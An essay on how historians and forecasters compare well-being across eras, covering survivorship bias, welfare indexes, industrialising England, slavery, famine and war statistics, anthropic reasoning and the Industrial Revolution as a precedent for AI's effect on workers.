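Written records reflect who could write and who was allowed to publish. Between 1962 and 1968, newspapers reported local famines in Indonesia, and the historian Pierre van der Eng added up 135,400 deaths from their reports. The government was restricting news about food shortages, so some famines may never have reached the papers. But journalists also did not subtract deaths that would have happened without the famines. Our World in Data therefore used zero as its lowest estimate and van der Eng's total as its highest.

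Observers may also have motives to exaggerate or play down a disaster, depending on whether they sympathise with the victims or with those accused of causing it. A governor who wants lower taxes for a province has a reason to report starvation, while one who fears dismissal has a reason to deny it. Historians can sometimes use these motives to judge a source, since a report of mass deaths is stronger evidence when it comes from the governor who feared dismissal than from the one who wanted tax relief.

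The record also underrepresents people who could not write. In England in the 1750s, only about 60% of men and 40% of women could sign their names when they married, and fewer could have written a long letter. Labourers mostly appear in documents that other people wrote about them, such as court cases and applications for poor relief. These records concentrate on the worst moments of people's lives, so they could make ordinary years look too grim. Landowners' letters and account books make life look too comfortable if a reader takes them as typical.

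Surviving buildings usually make the past look richer than it was. Suppose a district once had 50 stone houses and 950 cottages of timber and mud. If ten of the stone houses and one of the cottages are still standing, stone houses make up 91% of the surviving buildings, although they were only 5% of the original ones.

If the chance of survival is known, historians can correct for it by dividing the number of survivors by that chance:

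original number = surviving number / chance of survival

This gives 10 / 0.2 = 50 stone houses and 1 / (1/950) = 950 cottages. The cottage estimate is fragile because it depends on a single building. It would double if a second cottage had survived and be zero if none had. The formula also can't show what the lost cottages were like, since the surviving one was probably better built than most. Excavated post-holes and rubbish pits are a useful check because they can survive long after the cottage above them has gone.

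### A procedure for correcting the record

Historians can deal with most of these cases in four steps:

1. Name the filter. Identify what had to happen for a person, object or document to reach us, such as surviving childhood, enlisting or fleeing the country.
2. State its likely direction. Explain whether the missing cases were probably better or worse off than the ones we have, and mention any reason to expect the opposite.
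3. Bound its size. Calculate the result with the most extreme plausible assumptions about the missing cases.
4. Look for a source with a different filter. Two sources that leave out the same people can agree and both be wrong.

The third step is often simple arithmetic. If we can observe a share *s* of a population, and a share *r* of those people had some problem, then the share of the whole population with the problem must be between:

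*s* × *r* and *s* × *r* + (1 − *s*)

Researchers can put limits on the share of people who had a problem by assuming first that none of those missing from the record had it, then that all of them did. Suppose archaeologists have recovered 80% of the skeletons from each of two villages, and lesions appear on 20% of the recovered skeletons from the first and 60% from the second. The true share is then 16–36% in the first village and 48–68% in the second. These ranges don't overlap, so the missing skeletons can't reverse the ranking. If only 30% of the recovered skeletons from the second village had lesions, its range would be 24–44%, and the missing skeletons could reverse the ranking.

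This range allows for lost skeletons but not for people who died before their lesions formed. In the village with the deadlier disease, an archaeologist finds 10 skeletons with lesions and 40 children without any. Even if every adult without lesions had escaped the disease, between 10 and 50 of the 100 villagers could have caught it. The cemetery therefore gives no good reason to call this village healthier than the one where half the skeletons have lesions.

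Surviving records sometimes leave too wide a range of estimates to be useful. Suppose letters asking for poor relief survive from 5% of a county's labouring families, and three-quarters of those families mention hunger. The share of all labouring families who went hungry could be anything from about 4% to 99%. The families who wrote were probably worse off than average and had a reason to stress their need, so the true share is likely to be below 75%, but the letters can't narrow it much further. Household budgets, or burials in years when bread was expensive, would help more than another hundred letters of the same kind.

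## Combining indicators into one judgement

After historians have corrected each indicator for missing cases, they still have to combine the indicators into one judgement. This is easy when one era does better on every indicator. Since 1820, the rate of extreme poverty has fallen sharply and life expectancy has more than doubled, and the charts Karnofsky collected show fewer child deaths and more people able to read. Someone who cares mainly about health and someone who cares mainly about schooling would both choose the present, so they don't need to agree on how to weight the indicators.

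A single indicator can break dominance, though. Karnofsky's list also includes obesity, which has risen since 1975. With obesity included, the present no longer dominates 1820, but few people would change their verdict because of it.

Measurement errors can also hide dominance. Suppose life really improved on ten indicators, and the data for each have a 90% chance of showing the right direction. If the errors are independent, all ten will show an improvement only 35% of the time. One contrary indicator with poor data is therefore a weak reason to call two eras unrankable.

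### Industrialising England

The main indicators for England between 1760 and 1850 conflict with each other. The table follows Gallardo Albarrán's *Industrialization, health and human welfare* (2022), except for the last row.

| Indicator | 1760–1800 | 1800–1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Real wages | Fell by almost 0.3% a year | Rose |
| Life expectancy at birth | Rose by 5 years | Hardly changed |
| Working time | Rose | Stayed high, at about 3,200 hours a year compared with 2,500 in 1760 |
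| Income inequality | Rose quickly | Stayed high |
| Men's height | Disputed | Probably fell for part of the period, though changes in who was measured may explain the fall |

National averages also hide large differences between places. Maw, in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*, gives life expectancies around 1840 of 45 years in rural Surrey, 37 in London, 35 in Leeds and 25 in Manchester. Yet wages grew much faster in the industrial north than in the rural south from about 1770. Many workers could therefore choose between better pay and a longer life, but neither national series shows this trade-off.

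Maw's national figures look much better, with life expectancy rising from 25 years in 1721 to 40 in 1850. But most of Wrigley and Schofield's estimates for earlier periods are above 30, so 1721 is an unusually low starting point.

### How composite indexes set the trade-offs

One way to settle such conflicts is to combine the indicators into a single number. The best-known example is the UN's Human Development Index (HDI), which covers health, education and income. Statisticians first convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1:

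component = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The UN's Human Development Index scales life expectancy between a minimum of 20 years and a maximum of 85, and income between $100 and $75,000 a year. It uses the logarithm of income, so an extra $100 counts for more in a poor country. According to *Augmented Human Development*, the UN took the ordinary average of the components until 2010 and has since used the geometric mean, which for three components is the cube root of their product.

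These choices determine how much income a year of life is worth in the index. The table shows how much income a country could lose and still keep the same index score if its life expectancy rose by one year.

| Formula | Life expectancy 34, income $1,500 | Life expectancy 74, income $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | $145 (10%) | $3,870 (10%) |
| Geometric mean | $248 (17%) | $4,130 (10%) |
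| Geometric mean, with a minimum life expectancy of 25 instead of 20 | $356 (24%) | $4,520 (11%) |

The implied value of a year of life in the poorer country ranges from 10% to 24% of income, depending on technical choices that most readers never see. The economist Martin Ravallion has criticised composite indexes as arbitrary for this kind of reason.

Prados de la Escosura (2021), in *Augmented human development in the age of globalization*, extends the approach back to 1870 and adds political freedom. Our World in Data's *Augmented Human Development Index* gives the formula:

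index = (health × education × freedom × income)^(1/4)

The freedom component is a score for liberal democracy. If nothing else changes, a rise in this score from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the index by 19%, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 raises it by only 2%. A country with a score of zero for freedom would have an index of zero however healthy and rich its people were. Small errors in the low scores of dictatorships and colonies can therefore change the index considerably.

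Health and education scores also go through a curve that gives more credit for gains near the top of the scale. Raising life expectancy from 74 to 75 adds almost five times as much to the health component as raising it from 34 to 35. One argument for the curve is that gains become harder to achieve as life expectancy rises. But difficulty measures a society's achievement, and a year of life may be worth just as much to the person who lives it however hard it was to provide.

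In an earlier version of the index, Prados de la Escosura (2019) found that world human development had risen 5.3-fold since 1870 but was still below 0.5. The size of this increase depends on where zero is set, so it doesn't mean that life became 5.3 times as good. For example, a rise in life expectancy from 34 to 74 years is almost fourfold when measured from 20 years, but only a little more than twofold when measured from zero. The index is better evidence of when progress was fast or slow than of how much better life became.

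Scientia's *Health and Wealth in the 20th Century* reports that Italy's HDI in 1913 was 75% of America's, while a different measure of welfare put Italian living standards at about a third of the American level. These results don't necessarily conflict, because 75% of an HDI score can't be converted into an amount of money or a number of years.

### Longer lives against richer ones

The alternative measure is *consumption-equivalent welfare*, which expresses every difference between two societies as a change in consumption. In its simplest form, lifetime welfare is:

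*W* = *e* × (*b* + ln *c*)

Here *e* is life expectancy at birth, *c* is yearly consumption, ln is the natural logarithm, and *b* is the value of a year of life when consumption is 1.

Suppose consumption is 1.0 and life expectancy is 40 years in era A, compared with 1.2 and 36 years in era B. Since ln 1 is 0, welfare is 40*b* in era A and 36(*b* + 0.182) in era B. The two are equal when 4*b* = 6.56, so era B has higher welfare only if *b* is below about 1.64.

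| *b* | Era A | Era B | Consumption in A that would make it as good as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 42.6 | 1.07 |
| 1.64 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 80.0 | 78.6 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 200.0 | 186.6 | 0.71 |

The last column is the consumption equivalent. If *b* is 5, people in era A could lose 29% of their consumption before their lives became as bad as those in era B.

A year of life has no value in this formula when *b* + ln *c* is zero. With a *b* of 1.64, that happens when consumption falls to 19% of era A's level. Anyone who thinks life would still be worth living at that level should therefore choose era A.

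Economists usually estimate *b* from the extra pay people demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $600 for accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they receive $6 million for one expected death. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) uses $6 million as the value of a 40-year-old American's remaining life, which gives a *b* of 5 when average US consumption in 2007 is set to 1.

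To use that estimate for another era, historians have to adjust it for the difference in consumption. If people in era A consumed a twentieth as much as Americans did in 2007, *b* is 5 − ln 20, or about 2, and era A is better. If they consumed a fortieth as much, *b* is about 1.3, and era B is better. The ranking changes when consumption in era A is roughly $3 a day in 2007 prices, which is close to what many people lived on before 1800. Historians who compare two poor eras therefore need to show their results for several values of *b*.

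Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares made an influential calculation of this kind in "The Quantity of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality" (2005). According to a table of their results reproduced by PRB, a population research organisation, average world income rose from $2,983 in 1960 to $7,236 in 2000. Life expectancy rose from 49 to 67 years, a gain they valued at another $1,627 of yearly income. For the poorer half of countries, the gain in life expectancy was worth $1,456 a year, or 47% of their income in 2000. For the richer half it was worth 11%, so poor countries had caught up more than a comparison of incomes alone would show.

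Jones and Klenow add leisure and inequality:

*W* = *e* × (*b* + ln *c* + *v* − *σ*² / 2)

The value of leisure is *v*, and *σ*, the standard deviation of the logarithm of consumption, measures inequality. Jones and Klenow imagine someone who has an equal chance of being anyone in the country, as Harsanyi did. In 2005, French consumption was 60% of the American level, but the French lived about three years longer, worked less and had less inequality. Together these differences raised French welfare to 92% of the American level.

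Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, the correlation between welfare and GDP per head is 0.98. But the richest has more than 64 times the income of the poorest, which makes almost any other difference look small. When income changes by only about a third over several decades, as in industrialising England, changes in health and working hours can easily determine whether welfare rose or fell.

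The formula works worst for very poor people. In the appendix to *Beyond GDP?* (2016), a 40-year-old's remaining life is worth about 170 years of consumption in the US but only 13 in Malawi. The formula even implies that living longer would reduce the welfare of some people in the poorest countries. Jones and Klenow acknowledge that this may understate welfare in those countries. Very poor people generally go to great lengths to stay alive, which is a reason to distrust the formula at low incomes.

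The choice of baseline matters most here too. An American's consumption would have to fall to 1/106 of its current level to make life as bad as in Malawi, but a Malawian's would have to rise 796-fold to make life as good as in the US. The second figure is much larger because the years Malawians lose to shorter lives are valued at the high American rate. The two calculations give similar results for countries with similar incomes.

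### Was England better off in 1850?

Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong (2021), in *Optimism or pessimism?*, applied the Jones and Klenow approach to English workers, combining income, life expectancy, working time and inequality. They found that welfare fell by about 0.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, then rose by almost 0.7% a year until 1850, when it was only 22% higher than in 1760.

Part of the disagreement over this result comes from the start date. AIER, a free-market American think tank, emphasises that welfare rose by 39% between 1800 and 1850, compared with 32% for GDP per head. Both percentages are correct, but welfare was at a low point in 1800, about 12% below its 1760 level. A worker born in 1760 would have lived through most of the decline and little of the recovery.

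The decline before 1800 depends on the value placed on free time and equality. If life expectancy rose from 35 to 40 years, wages fell by 11% and nothing else changed, 1800 would score higher than 1760 on the simple formula for any *b* above about 0.9. For someone who consumed a twentieth as much as an American in 2007, *b* is about 2. Longer hours and greater inequality therefore turned a gain into a loss. The HDI, which includes neither, shows an improvement over the same years.

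The weight to give longer working hours is debatable. If a worker is awake for 16 hours a day, or 5,840 hours a year, the increase from 2,500 to 3,200 working hours reduced free time by 21%. One simple way to value this loss is to add *a* × ln(free time) to the formula, where *a* is the weight on free time. With a weight of 0.5, the lost time is as bad as an 11% cut in consumption, and with a weight of 1, it is as bad as a 21% cut. The difference between these two results is equivalent to more than half of the 22% gain that Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong found for the whole period. Workers who chose longer hours to buy more sugar or cloth also lost less than those whose employers forced them to work longer.

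Gallardo Albarrán's earlier study, *A composite perspective on British living standards during the Industrial Revolution* (2016), gave a more positive result, with welfare rising throughout 1781–1851, at first because of better health and later because of higher wages. Including health also made the disputes between rival wage series less important. The later start date may partly explain why the two studies differ, since working hours had already been rising for two decades by 1781.

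The ages a study includes can affect its result as much as the dates it covers. In another study, of a Spanish industrial town, Gallardo Albarrán (2022) found that leaving out the youngest people would have understated welfare growth by more than 50%, because survival improved most among small children.

The English average also hides the difference between living in Surrey and living in Manchester. If *b* is 2 for a labourer in Surrey, a newborn in Manchester would have needed about five times as much consumption to make up for living 25 years instead of 45. Even if *b* is 1, the newborn would have needed more than twice as much. Northern wages were higher, but hardly by that much. An adult who moved to Manchester had already survived childhood and would have lost fewer years, so moving could have made sense for him even if it was terrible for his future children.

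Gallardo Albarrán and de Jong leave out education, pollution and factory discipline, but suspect that including them would support their view that workers' lives changed little before 1850. The safest conclusion is that English workers were probably somewhat better off in 1850 than in 1760, though someone who valued free time highly could reasonably disagree.

### Two attempts to judge all of history

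Muehlhauser and Karnofsky asked a much broader question, whether life has improved over thousands of years. Both collected indicators and judged them together, without using a formula.

| | Muehlhauser | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1000 BCE to 2000 CE | Prehistory to the present |
| Indicators | Life expectancy, GDP per head, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity, democracy | 16 aspects of life, from hunger to job satisfaction |
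| Verdict | Gains since the Industrial Revolution are far larger than any earlier change | Life probably got worse with farming, then much better in the last 200 years, and is now better than ever |
| Main gaps | Happiness, social life, slavery | Most of life before 1300, and job satisfaction, relationships and meaning even in recent times |

In Muehlhauser's figures, average life expectancy may have varied by about five years before industrialisation and has risen by about 36 since. GDP per head, in 1990 prices, stayed between $90 and $200 until 1800 and reached $6,539 in 2000. These differences are so large that no plausible weighting of these indicators would reverse the judgement that conditions have improved.

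The six series provide less independent support than they seem to. Energy use, war-making capacity and GDP all depend heavily on technology, and the early poverty estimates come largely from GDP. Some of the flat lines before 1800 are also assumptions. For life expectancy, Muehlhauser drew a slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years to represent what historians seem to believe, and for democracy he used zero because the dataset begins in 1800. The charts are therefore much stronger evidence that recent gains were enormous than that little changed before them.

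To avoid choosing charts that fitted a conclusion, Karnofsky went through all the charts on Our World in Data and picked the most relevant. Most showed improvement over the last two centuries, although mental health looked flat and deaths from drug use had risen since 1990.

Karnofsky's guess that farming made life worse is close to a dominance argument. He assumes that about 75% of people before 10,000 BCE lived in nomadic, fairly equal groups, the midpoint of a range from 50% to 100%. Settled societies had more hierarchy and slavery, and perhaps twice the rate of violent death. He found no clear benefit for the average person, though this is partly because there is so little data. He says he could change his mind if settled foragers turned out to have been common before farming, or if the very low estimates of prehistoric life expectancy proved right. A rise from 20 to 30 years would be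 a large benefit to weigh against the loss of freedom.

Karnofsky's judgement of the last 200 years covers only humans. He thinks life has become much worse for animals because of factory farming and calls this a major complication. Farmers now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for every person. Someone who gives those animals even modest weight could conclude that the world as a whole has got worse, and no amount of evidence about human health or income would refute that conclusion.

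### Slavery and material measures

Allen's finding that enslaved people in the mid-19th-century United States were not extremely poor should worry anyone who judges an era by consumption. Their consumption was slightly above his basic-needs poverty line, so by that measure they were better off than a free labourer in India who fell just below it.

The finding may well be accurate, because owners had a financial reason to keep workers fed. But it also shows how much a poverty line leaves out, since an owner could whip an enslaved woman, sell her children and prevent her from leaving without changing the cost of the food and clothing she received.

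More elaborate measures include only some of the harm. Consumption-equivalent welfare would reflect shorter lives and longer hours, and the HDI would reflect the lack of schooling. Neither includes violence or the loss of family. Prados de la Escosura's index includes political freedom, but a national score can hide how a minority lived. In 1860, about one in eight people in the United States were enslaved, while many of the others had elections and a free press.

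Muehlhauser thought that the share of people who were not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom. He gave up estimating it because the data were too poor and because slavery, serfdom and debt bondage are hard to separate across centuries. Karnofsky also found that estimates of the number of enslaved people varied widely. Both verdicts therefore leave out the long-run history of slavery, one of the worst things people have done to each other, and including it could change the ranking of eras before about 1800.

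Historians can at least report slavery separately, with a range for the number of people affected, instead of letting an average obscure it. They can also look at what enslaved people did when they had a choice. Many risked death to escape places where they had regular food. According to the economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, freed people in the American South cut their working hours by roughly a third after emancipation, although this reduced what they could produce.

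## Using comparisons between eras in forecasts and policy

It seems reasonable to expect 200 years of improvement in people's lives to continue for another 20 only if its causes also continue and the record is long enough to tell a trend from luck. The forecaster also can't have picked the starting date because the trend looks good from there.

The strength of the inference depends heavily on what counts as one observation. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance that something will happen again when we know only how often it has happened before:

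chance = (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The rule of succession estimates the chance that an event will happen in the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of trials so far and *s* is the number in which the event happened. If life improved in all 20 decades since 1820, the chance that it will improve in the next one is 21/22, or 95%. But those decades shared many causes of improvement, such as modern medicine and fossil fuels, so the 95% applies only while those causes last. For a change as large as industrialisation, it is better to count whole eras. Counting industrialisation alone gives one improvement in one trial, or 67%. Adding the start of farming, if we think it made life worse, gives one improvement in two trials, or 50%.

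Karnofsky, who leans towards that view of farming, reasons similarly without the formula. If he came to trust the very low estimates of prehistoric life expectancy, which depend on how archaeologists estimate age at death from skeletons, he might conclude that health had improved slowly throughout history. He would then return to a "stronger default" of expecting science and technology to keep making life better. New evidence about happiness could instead persuade him that technology has done more harm than good.

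### Two forecasts about famine

In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted that famine would soon overwhelm many poor countries. They advised the United States to stop sending food to countries it couldn't save, including India. A year later, the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes by governments.

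The World Peace Foundation counts fewer than 9 million deaths in great famines from 1970 to 2022, so Ehrlich's forecast for a single decade was more than 20 times too high. The world's population did double, from about 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion around 2011, so the error didn't come from overestimating population growth.

Part of the mistake was using an unusually bad period as the baseline. Both books were written just after droughts had ruined India's harvests in 1965 and 1966, when the country was importing around 10 million tonnes of grain a year. They also underestimated how fast harvests could grow. Indian farmers planted new high-yielding wheat, with more fertiliser and irrigation, and raised the wheat harvest from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. Both books treated famine mainly as a result of too many people and too little food, although government policy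 had been a major cause of the worst recent famine, in China.

The warnings can't explain much of India's success, although defenders of such forecasts sometimes credit them with preventing the disaster. The Indian government had already bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican wheat seed in 1966, before either book appeared. If the United States had followed the Paddocks' advice, it would have abandoned India just before Indian harvests rose sharply.

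By the early 2000s, many people had become too optimistic instead. The World Peace Foundation says that the trends at the time justified talk of eliminating famine forever, which seems too generous. Famine deaths had fallen enormously, but partly because there were fewer large wars and governments were more willing to let food through. If armies blocked the roads again, better crops would not help people much.

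Those political conditions have since worsened. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counted 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, the most since its records began in 1946, and about 244,600 deaths from organised violence. The earlier trends justified a conditional forecast that famine deaths would stay low if wars stayed rare and aid kept arriving.

### Why quiet decades prove little about war

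Twenty years of data can reveal a trend in child mortality, which changes gradually, but may not reveal one in war deaths, because a few enormous wars cause most of them. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights varied as much as the sizes of wars. If the average height stayed the same, about 180 million people would be only 17 cm tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A sample of a few thousand people would probably include no giants, and its average would be far too low.

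Suppose wars usually kill 1 million people per decade, but each decade has an independent 5% chance of wars that kill 100 million. The long-run average is about 6 million per decade. But a 200-year record has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no such decade, and a historian with that record would put the average at 1 million.

Cirillo and Taleb collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They estimate that the true average death toll of large conflicts, scaled to today's population, is about twice the recorded average. They found that conflicts with more than 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average, so 60 years without one is weak evidence that the world has become more peaceful.

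If such wars start at random and at a steady rate, the chance of a quiet period is:

chance of no war in *t* years = *e*^(−*t* / *g*)

Here *g* is the average gap between wars. The next table applies this formula to Cirillo and Taleb's gaps.

| How deaths are counted | Average gap | Chance of 60 quiet years | Quiet years needed to bring the chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 93 years | 52% | About 280 |
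| Scaled to today's population | 35 years | 18% | About 105 |

Scaling war deaths by population makes a quiet period more informative, but 60 years is still too short to show that the risk of a major war has fallen. The estimated gaps between wars may also be too long, because historians know less about ancient wars, though Cirillo and Taleb think it implausible that historians missed a war with a million or more deaths in Europe, Asia or Africa.

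By contrast, about four great famines have begun per decade since 1950. At that rate, a decade with none would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Ten quiet years are therefore much stronger evidence of a fall in the rate of famines than in the rate of huge wars.

Clauset tested whether wars between states became less frequent or less deadly after the Second World War. He defined large wars as those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, and counted 19 between 1823 and 1939 but only five between 1940 and 2003. He simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, and about 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. The pattern would have to continue for roughly another 100 years before researchers using the usual statistical tests could distinguish it from chance.

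Starting in 1945 makes luck harder to rule out, since any period that begins just after the deadliest war on record will look peaceful. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, compares belief in a "long peace" to the sharpshooter fallacy, in which a man fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. It quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who in the 1850s, less than 60 years before the First World War, called Britain's recent peace of nearly 40 years unparalleled.

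### The case that war has declined

Clauset's result doesn't show that the risk stayed the same. If a coin's chance of landing heads drops from 50% to 40%, we would expect eight heads in the next 20 tosses instead of ten, and nobody could tell from those tosses that the chance had changed. Clauset accepts that the risk may have changed but thinks the change can't have been dramatic.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a response to an essay by Taleb, Pinker argues that the long peace is a fact about the past rather than a forecast, and that other evidence suggests it was more than luck. Rich countries shortened military service, conquest of territory became rare, and countries such as France and Germany stopped planning for war with each other. He also points out that war could have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive.

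Better data have strengthened the case for a decline in war. Clauset used a dataset that includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out in *After the Hemoclysm* that it therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the 19th century look too peaceful. They used a newer list of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011 and found that wars began much less often after 1950. But their list counts only soldiers killed in battle, so it records roughly 100,000 deaths for China's Taiping rebellion, which historians estimate killed tens of millions.

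*Statistical sightings of better angels* (Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, 2020) also identifies 1950 as the most likely turning point, using the older data. Since researchers found this date by searching for the best break, the same wars can't provide a fully independent test of it. Spagat and colleagues partly answer this objection with historical evidence. The political scientist Robert Jervis had argued in 1980, long before these statistical studies, that the Korean War transformed the Cold War. Both sides also learned from the war how dangerous it was to try to overturn the status quo by force.

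Conventional wars probably did become rarer after 1950, but the risk of another war on the scale of the Second World War is much less certain. As a rule of thumb, if something hasn't happened in *n* years, its yearly chance could still be as high as about 3/*n*. No war that deadly has begun in the 81 years since 1945, so the yearly chance could be anywhere from almost zero to 3.7%. At 3.7% a year, the chance of one within 50 years would be 85%.

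A government that cuts spending on diplomacy or arms control because the last few decades were quiet is relying on weak evidence. Pinker warns about the opposite mistake of preparing for every imaginable disaster, and so wasting money or starting wars to prevent unlikely threats. Estimates of how a disaster could happen and what would make it less likely are a better guide than the quiet record or the worst case alone.

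### Disasters that would leave no observers

Some disasters may be missing from our past because nobody would have survived to study them. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this leads people to underestimate the risk of events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of a catastrophe that only 10% of intelligent species survive, then on average 500 planets would avoid it and the species on another 50 would survive it. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, would have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If no species could survive the catastrophe, no observers would find one in their past, however high the risk was.

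Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that this creates a survivorship bias. A commenter on Rose's post about the paper (2024) explains why with an example. Suppose a deadly eruption has either a 50% or a 10% chance of happening each year, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. People survive the first year half the time if the risk is high, but nine times out of ten if it is low. After surviving a year, they should therefore lower the probability of the high risk from 50% to 36%:

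0.5 × 0.5 / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.36

People whose record doesn't include an event should change their estimate of its risk in the same way whether the event would have killed everyone or is rain. If *P* is the chance of the event, the chance of a record without it is 1 − *P* in both cases. Past frequency can still be a bad estimate of the risk, but the same is true of rain in a place where it hasn't rained yet.

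The main question is whether we should take our survival for granted or count it as evidence. Ćirković and colleagues compare only planets that still have observers, which ignores that dangerous planets are less likely to have any. Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* finds that their argument works only if there are very many inhabited planets and we reason as though we were drawn at random from a very specific group of observers. In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden calculated that with two planets, one way of reasoning about observers gives about 38.5% instead of 36%, but he doubted that the effect could be large.

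Thomas's objection is convincing, so the lack of an extinction in our past is evidence that extinction is unlikely. It may still be weak evidence, especially for new dangers such as nuclear war, which has been possible for only about 80 years. Observer selection is hardly a problem for historians of famine, plague and ordinary war, because even the Black Death left millions of witnesses.

### The Industrial Revolution as a precedent for AI

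Some writers use early industrial Britain to predict how AI will affect workers. In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson emphasise the hand-loom weavers, whose earnings collapsed in the early 19th century as mechanised weaving spread. They argue that automation raises wages only if it also creates enough new work and workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. They doubt that AI will meet these conditions automatically.

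The weavers were doing unusually well around 1800 because spinning machines had made yarn cheap and increased the demand for weaving. Their fall therefore looks larger when measured from that peak than from 1760. For English workers as a whole, the estimates discussed earlier show welfare falling by about 12% between 1760 and 1800, then rising by 39% by 1850. A forecaster who uses this history as a guide to AI will expect decades of losses if they look at 1760 to 1800, and steady gains if they start in 1800. Comparing 1760 with today shows a large improvement, but the weavers died before most of it happened.

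These comparisons are all with an earlier date, so none shows what would have happened without the machines. War with France, poor harvests and rapid population growth also hurt English workers before 1815. The pace of change may differ too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. If it spreads much faster, workers may have less time to retrain, but the gains may also reach them sooner. The Industrial Revolution is a single case, so it is more useful for identifying possible problems than for estimating how long they would last.

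### A forecast question about world hunger

Forecasters asked whether world hunger will fall over the next two years could disagree about the answer even after all the data are in, because "hunger" could mean undernourishment, food insecurity or even being unable to afford a healthy diet. UN News' *Global hunger declines again but progress remains uneven across regions* reports that 2.69 billion people could not afford a healthy diet in 2025.

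A better question is whether FAO's estimate of the share of the world's people who are undernourished will be lower for 2027 than for 2025, using the figures for both years from the first edition of *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World* to include 2027.

| Choice | In this question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of people undernourished | The share can fall while the number rises |
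| Population | The world | Regions can move in different directions |
| Baseline | 2025 | An earlier year could already guarantee a fall |
| Data vintage | One edition for both years | FAO revises its earlier estimates |

In Africa, for example, the undernourishment rate fell from 20.3% in 2024 to 20.0% in 2025, while the number of undernourished people probably rose slightly, to 309 million.

Data revisions can also change whether a forecast counts as correct. Suppose a forecaster in 2025 had predicted that the world hunger rate would fall by at least 0.4 percentage points between 2024 and 2025. The 2025 rate was 7.8%, so the forecast was right if we use the 2024 rate of 8.2% in allAfrica's *Slight Decrease in Global Hunger As Inequalities Widen, Says UN Interagency Report* (2025), but wrong if we use the revised rate of 8.1%.

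The rules should also cover unlikely outcomes. If the two published percentages are equal, the answer is "no". If FAO publishes no estimate for 2027 by the end of 2028, the question is void.

A forecaster estimating the chance that hunger will fall again could start with the three yearly falls since 2022, from which Laplace's rule gives an 80% chance of a fourth. This is probably too high, because the falls may be a recovery from a bad period. Eco-Business' *UN report* notes that hunger had risen sharply in 2020 and 2021. The rate in 2025 was only slightly below its 2015 level of 8.0%.

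FAO's chief economist, Máximo Torero, presents a simulation in which 510 to 520 million people are undernourished in 2030. Reaching 515 million would require a fall of 26 million a year, compared with about 14 million a year since 2022. The simulation includes higher food prices caused by the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, but not El Niño or other extreme weather. A forecaster might therefore put the probability of a further decline at about 65%, since the recent trend and the simulation both show a decline but a major shock could reverse it for a year or two.

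Suppose the 2028 edition puts the rate at 7.6% for 2027 and revises the 2025 rate from 7.8% to 7.5%. The answer is "no", even though 7.6% is lower than the 7.8% forecasters had seen.
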